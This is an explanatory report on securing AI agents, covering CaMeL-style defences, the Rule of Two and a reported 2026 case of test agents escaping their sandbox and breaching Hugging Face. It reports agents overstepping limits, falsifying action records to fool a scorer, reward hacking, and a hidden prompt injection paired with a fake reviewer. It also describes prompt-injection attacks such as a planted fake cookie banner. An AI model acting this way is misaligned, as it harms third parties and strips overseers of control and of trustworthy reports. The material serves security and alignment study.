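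False information is more dangerous when it steers the agent's actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it writes a long program with branches for whatever might appear. One common branch closes cookie banners. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported it as real, and the program clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website. The agent followed its plan throughout, and rules against such attacks are hard to write because a click at certain coordinates could do anything. Neither checking the page's underlying code nor consulting a second model reliably stopped the attacks.

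Rules can fail too, sometimes without anyone noticing. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a different defence that checked the destination of each payment or message against a list of approved ones. It looked for inputs with names such as "recipient", "to" or "email", but AgentDojo's email tool calls its input "recipients", so the check never ran on an email. This mistake caused no errors, and none of the paper's attack success rates depended on the check, so the scores were the same as they would have been with a working one. Trying to send a message to a forbidden address would have quickly exposed the mistake.

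CaMeL checks tool calls one at a time, so it can't enforce a requirement that the agent make a certain call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must resolve each incident ticket or pass it to a specialist before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps every path the program could take and checks them all before anything runs. If a path leaves a ticket open, the privileged model gets that path back and has to repair the program. This also helps with reliability, because it catches steps that the model left out by mistake. However, it can't verify that a ticket was resolved correctly.

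The user has to decide any case the rules don't settle, and the DeepMind researchers admit that this can lead to careless approvals. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. A longer list of approved addresses reduces the number of requests, but more people might then receive a document by mistake. Willison is also nervous about asking users to write the rules, because he still struggles with the permission system of Amazon's cloud after two decades in application security.

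### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most companies can't build a custom interpreter, but they can apply a simpler rule when they choose an agent's tools. Willison warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into stealing data. GitHub's official connector for AI agents had all three in a single tool. It could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes.

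Vendors usually repair such flaws by removing one part of the trifecta, the assistant's ability to send data out. For example, they stop it from loading pictures from unknown websites. But a vendor can't protect a user who combines an email tool from one company with a web tool from another, because each tool may be harmless alone.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session:

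- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have a person approve its actions, or an equally reliable check. Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

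The assistant that sends Bob his document has all three properties if other people can edit the notes. Under the Rule of Two, a person would have to check each message to anyone who isn't a trusted recipient. CaMeL with a list of approved addresses has much the same effect for this request. CaMeL is more useful for longer tasks because it labels each value separately. An address the user typed can stay trusted after the agent reads a hostile web page, whereas the Rule of Two treats the whole session as exposed.

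In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. In an addition to the post, he pointed out that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things as safe, though it can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads customers' comments and posts replies on a company's public page could be made to advertise a fraud under the company's name. He admits that making an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

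The other pairs aren't safe either. An agent that reads strangers' mail and private files but can't act may still give its user a false summary. Meta counts misinformation among the less serious results of prompt injection, which is reasonable for a restaurant recommendation but less so for a payment deadline. The agents that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases had the remaining pair, sensitive access and the power to change things, and neither needed any text from a stranger to do it. One of Meta's own examples of a compliant design is a coding agent that can change production systems as long as it reads only trusted material. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that companies need least privilege as well.

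OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The Rule of Two doesn't determine which actions are authorised, because it concerns which abilities an agent combines rather than what a particular task requires. A CaMeL rule can determine this for a single action if someone has written the rule.

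### How much usefulness security has to cost

Some researchers call the loss of usefulness a valuable trade-off. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper in which 11 of them, from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The loss is unavoidable for some tasks. If a user says "do whatever Bob asks in his email", the steps have to come from the email, so a system that never lets an email supply the steps can't do the job.

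However, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures in the tests occurred because the privileged model had to finish its program before seeing any data. Suppose the meeting notes say that Bob's new address is in the staff directory. An ordinary assistant would open the directory, but CaMeL does so only if the privileged model has already included that step in its program. The model also has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add the output formats to the tool descriptions. This is tedious but only has to be done once.

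A better planner should anticipate more, and their results suggest that it does. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the instruction and data channels lowered the rate for those two by another 0.85 points. The trend was less regular on their version of AgentDojo, where Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the setting looked like a test of attacks.

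Foerster and colleagues found that better instructions helped too. With a generic prompt, their first screen-operating version of CaMeL completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. They then told the privileged model to write programs that look at the screen and test each assumption before acting, and gave it standard routines for common obstacles. With these changes, the system completed 35 of the same 60 tasks. Swapping the model that operates the screen made hardly any difference, so the quality of the plan seems to matter most. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo.

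They report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on such tasks, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. In the underlying test, the system completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. Five attempts are acceptable for changing a font, where someone can pick the best result, but they don't help with sending an email, because the recipient gets the first one even if it is wrong.

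Another way to improve planning is to plan one step at a time. Fides, a similar design from Microsoft, calls the privileged model again after each action, with the untrusted content blanked out. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, Fides did about as well as their version of CaMeL within five attempts, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while their version used 1.88 times as many.

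The evidence therefore doesn't show that security always reduces task completion by a fixed amount. Better planners and better instructions recover part of the loss, and checking programs in advance, as CaMeLoT does, may recover more by repairing a plan before a rule blocks it halfway through. But Peters-Gill, Foerster and their colleagues all ran their tests without rules on tool calls. They measured only the loss from hiding untrusted text from the planner, and a company that also wants to stop the planted address has to add the loss from the rules. *Kairos* tested CaMeL with rules, and it completed less than half as many tasks as some undefended agents. Nobody has yet shown that a strong planner with a full set of sensible rules completes nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent.

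A reliability team working on the meeting-notes assistant would start with the completion rate. It would find out why so many ordinary requests fail, document what the tools return, and add the missing branches. If it looked only at that rate, it would probably choose the undefended agent, which completes the most requests when there are no attacks. A security team would start by separating the two models and writing rules for sending email. Those rules would block email to the stranger's address, but the team might then release an assistant that fails on half its requests and still sends files to the wrong Bob.

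For an assistant that reads text from strangers and can send out company files, separation is the better place to start, because no amount of testing on ordinary requests provides the same protection. The security team then needs the reliability team's tests almost immediately, because users who can't get their work done will approve every request or go back to an assistant without the rules.

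## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

CaMeL protects an agent's plan from outsiders, but an agent can also make a harmful plan on its own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did this and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody outside OpenAI had attacked or tricked them.

Two reports on the break-in appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the events and the company's repairs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and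 had the right to remove confidential details.

### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters and standing instructions that its products have. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal OpenAI server that they all shared.

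The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the target program can't be exploited through the specified weakness, and 198 tasks have never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for workarounds and noticed that they could leave notes for each other on the package server. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Agents also used flaws in the server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They broke into Hugging Face using these credentials and weaknesses in its own systems.

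About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

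Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm about agents' activity in OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation, and a day later OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably the intruders.

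Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to agents using the package server in the same way, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the server. Staff then found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and fixed the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day.

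IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes these gaps in monitoring and governance. Those gaps explain why the activity went on for so long, but not why the agents began it.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most were instead searching Hugging Face for information about the program that would score their work.

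Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and for clues about it in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have got full marks without breaking into Hugging Face.

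The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model classified the agents, and the researchers had no time to check its work in detail.

### Three readings of the same event

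For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion except that the attacker was several hundred programs, which were trying to get in and hid some of what they were doing. From OpenAI's perspective there was no attacker, and the case belongs with the uncompromised models in the US government's consultation. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into safety or security categories.

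Engineers who start from reliability would look at the impossible tasks. A reliable agent that can't do a task reports this and stops. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board. So the agents failed under conditions that nobody had designed to make them fail, which is usually the case with a reliability problem.

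But the agents behaved quite consistently. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Repeating the test would have shown that they usually did the wrong thing.

On the security reading, the agents got out because of weaknesses in their environment. A single server supplied their packages, carried their messages and, because of its flaws, connected them to the internet. OpenAI now wants several controls that don't depend on one another. Suppose each of three controls fails against a determined agent 5% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail about once in 8,000 cases. If they all rely on the same server, one flaw there can defeat all of them, and the chance that all three fail stays near 5%.

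This explains how the agents got out, but most programs in a poorly secured sandbox stay there because they don't look for a way out. For that reason, OpenAI also treats the incident as misalignment, in which a model works towards something its developer doesn't want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

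OpenAI found part of the cause in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it closely resembles the specification gaming among NIST's examples. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on.

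The claim that nobody attacked the agents needs qualifying. An agent that opened the message board found requests and assignments from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues say it may have taken them for instructions. For an agent new to the board, this resembles prompt injection by another agent. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels. But messages on the board can't explain the behaviour of the agents that set it up, and only 25 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining.

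### How to tell a mistake from a pursued aim

For an engineer's purposes, an agent has an aim if it keeps pursuing the same result when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings or a will. An agent that makes a mistake acts on a false belief about what it is allowed to do or what its action will cause, and should stop once it has the right information.

In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The agents' own reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues read later, contradicts this. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents wrote such passages before acting, so these can't be after-the-fact excuses like those the Replit agent produced after deleting data. Written reasoning can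 still leave out what drove a choice, so it is better to look at what the agents did as well.

When Hugging Face rejected the agents' connections as coming from bots, the agents looked for other connections it would accept. An agent that has only misunderstood what it is allowed to do doesn't usually work around obstacles. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified the record of at least one action, so that they seemed to run one command while another ran instead. These were small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer, and the researchers found little sign that agents wanted to deceive people. However, one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

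The agents' occasional restraint is similar evidence. One asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. If some agents could recognise these limits, it is hard to argue that the others didn't know there were any.

The agents' exact aim is less clear. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, which doesn't fit the idea that each was chasing its own score. They may have been trying to get everyone a passing score, or their training in teamwork may have left them with a habit of helping other agents. They were also mistaken about the scorer, though their mistake concerned how OpenAI would mark the test, not what OpenAI allowed.

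The evidence has other weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so their account may be too charitable to the agents. They also used samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents knew they were breaking the rules.

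A separate test by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, is harder to judge. AISI asked agents to attack a simulated network and deliberately gave them access to the real internet. It listed the systems they could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks this gap may have contributed to what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions AISI hadn't authorized. Willison notes that most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and finds it entirely unsurprising that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

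An agent in that position could mistake a real website for part of the simulation. But in one of the incidents Willison describes, an agent offered a software project a change containing a hidden prompt injection, then used a second agent that pretended to have reviewed the code. A misunderstanding about scope might explain why it chose that target, but not why it used a fake reviewer, unless it thought the reviewers were simulated too.

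### Whether the remedy depends on the answer

Cutting off the agents' route to the internet works regardless of their goals. OpenAI has restricted outside connections, put risky code in stronger sandboxes and added a second layer of network controls. It has also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

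The right fix depends on why the agents broke in. Their instructions had already ruled out other methods, and they put their effort into getting round that rule. Clearer instructions and a test without impossible tasks would be enough to fix a misunderstanding, but not this. The developer has to change what training rewards, or the agents will look for a way round the next obstacle too. OpenAI is adding rewards for staying within limits, and thresholds at which staff must step in during training.

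Even then, instructions can help. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, and the models became up to 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. A model may therefore pursue a forbidden route under one prompt but not under another, so it is risky to describe the aim as a fixed property of the model.

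METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, including which motives led to them and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI could not examine how the behaviour arose in training because that was outside the agreed scope.

### Measuring whether agents stay within scope

Since July, developers and testers have published rates for how often agents go beyond what their users authorised. Two of these comparisons, one from OpenAI and one from AISI, rank the same models in opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the figures from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates behind AISI's finding, which was published on 28 September.

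| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack nobody had asked for | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. AISI simulated everything, including the victims, and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. The rates therefore don't predict what customers will see, but they are some evidence of how the models behave when the filters are off, as they were in July.

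Both rows can be right, because the tests set different tasks. AISI's rate also depends on both willingness and skill. If it counts only completed attacks, a weaker model that tries and fails looks better behaved than it is, and some of the difference between Sol and Astra may come from Astra's greater ability. Completed attacks matter more to a possible victim, but a company that wants to know whether a new model stays within limits better than the old one would also need the rate of attempts.

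OpenAI has also used scope as a reason not to release a model. On 28 September, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation and for telling users what it had done. In tests, it went ahead without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra. Neither Rai nor Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a rate or a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

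The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task gets hard. Jain described a balance between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up when it meets obstacles, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("OpenAI cancels the release of a new AI model"). The research model behind the July attack had also been trained to persist. Two models don't establish a rule, but a team that measures only how many tasks its agents finish could easily and unknowingly push them toward overstepping their limits.

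Another incident, on 20 September, led to a wider halt. An agent in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra and was supposed to work offline, got past a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. It detected the problem in minutes instead of days, but its response was slow by the standard of its August plan, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

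AISI has also had to improve its own containment. On 1 October it published an update on the security of its tests, including the work it still has to do.

### What an average rate can't show, and what containment leaves in place

A low average rate may make a system that searches for ways to reach its goal seem safer than it is. In the July figures, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most 3.5% of the total, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Among agents that had spent a few hours on the message board, the rate was over 90%. A test without a message board would have measured a far lower rate, and nobody at OpenAI had planned for the board.

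The agents also shared what they found. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, and if that agent posts its method, the others can use it. The average success rate before the discovery is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on what the agents do afterward.

OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside findings on evaluation awareness, the problem Mallah raised, that agents can recognise when they are being tested.

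Safety depends on how the model behaves as well as on the sandbox. In early July, OpenAI closed the flaw it knew about and restarted the same kind of test, and the agents found another flaw. A deployed agent also can't be fully sealed off. An agent that maintains a customer's servers needs real access to them, so its habit of using whatever access it can find carries over to places where OpenAI controls no sandbox.

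Rates help against that habit if someone measures them early and repeatedly. In the example above, making each agent a hundred times less likely to escape cuts the chance of any escape from 86% to about 2%. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that forbidden probing had increased during training. Measuring it during the run would have warned OpenAI before the agents took ExploitGym.

If OpenAI had given the problem to reliability engineers first, they would probably have asked why nobody had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Removing those tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, would have taken away most of the pressure to cheat. But the route to the internet would have stayed open, and an agent with a broken tool or a missing file could still have used it. Agents had started probing the package server in May because of such problems.

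Security engineers would have isolated the agents from each other and from the internet, and stopped the tests after the alarm in June. Containment has to come first in a test of hacking skills, because Hugging Face had no say in the experiment and its protection shouldn't depend on anyone correctly understanding the agents' goals. But containment would not have changed the research model's habits, and OpenAI would have had little reason to look for them if the test had ended with a report of "no breach".
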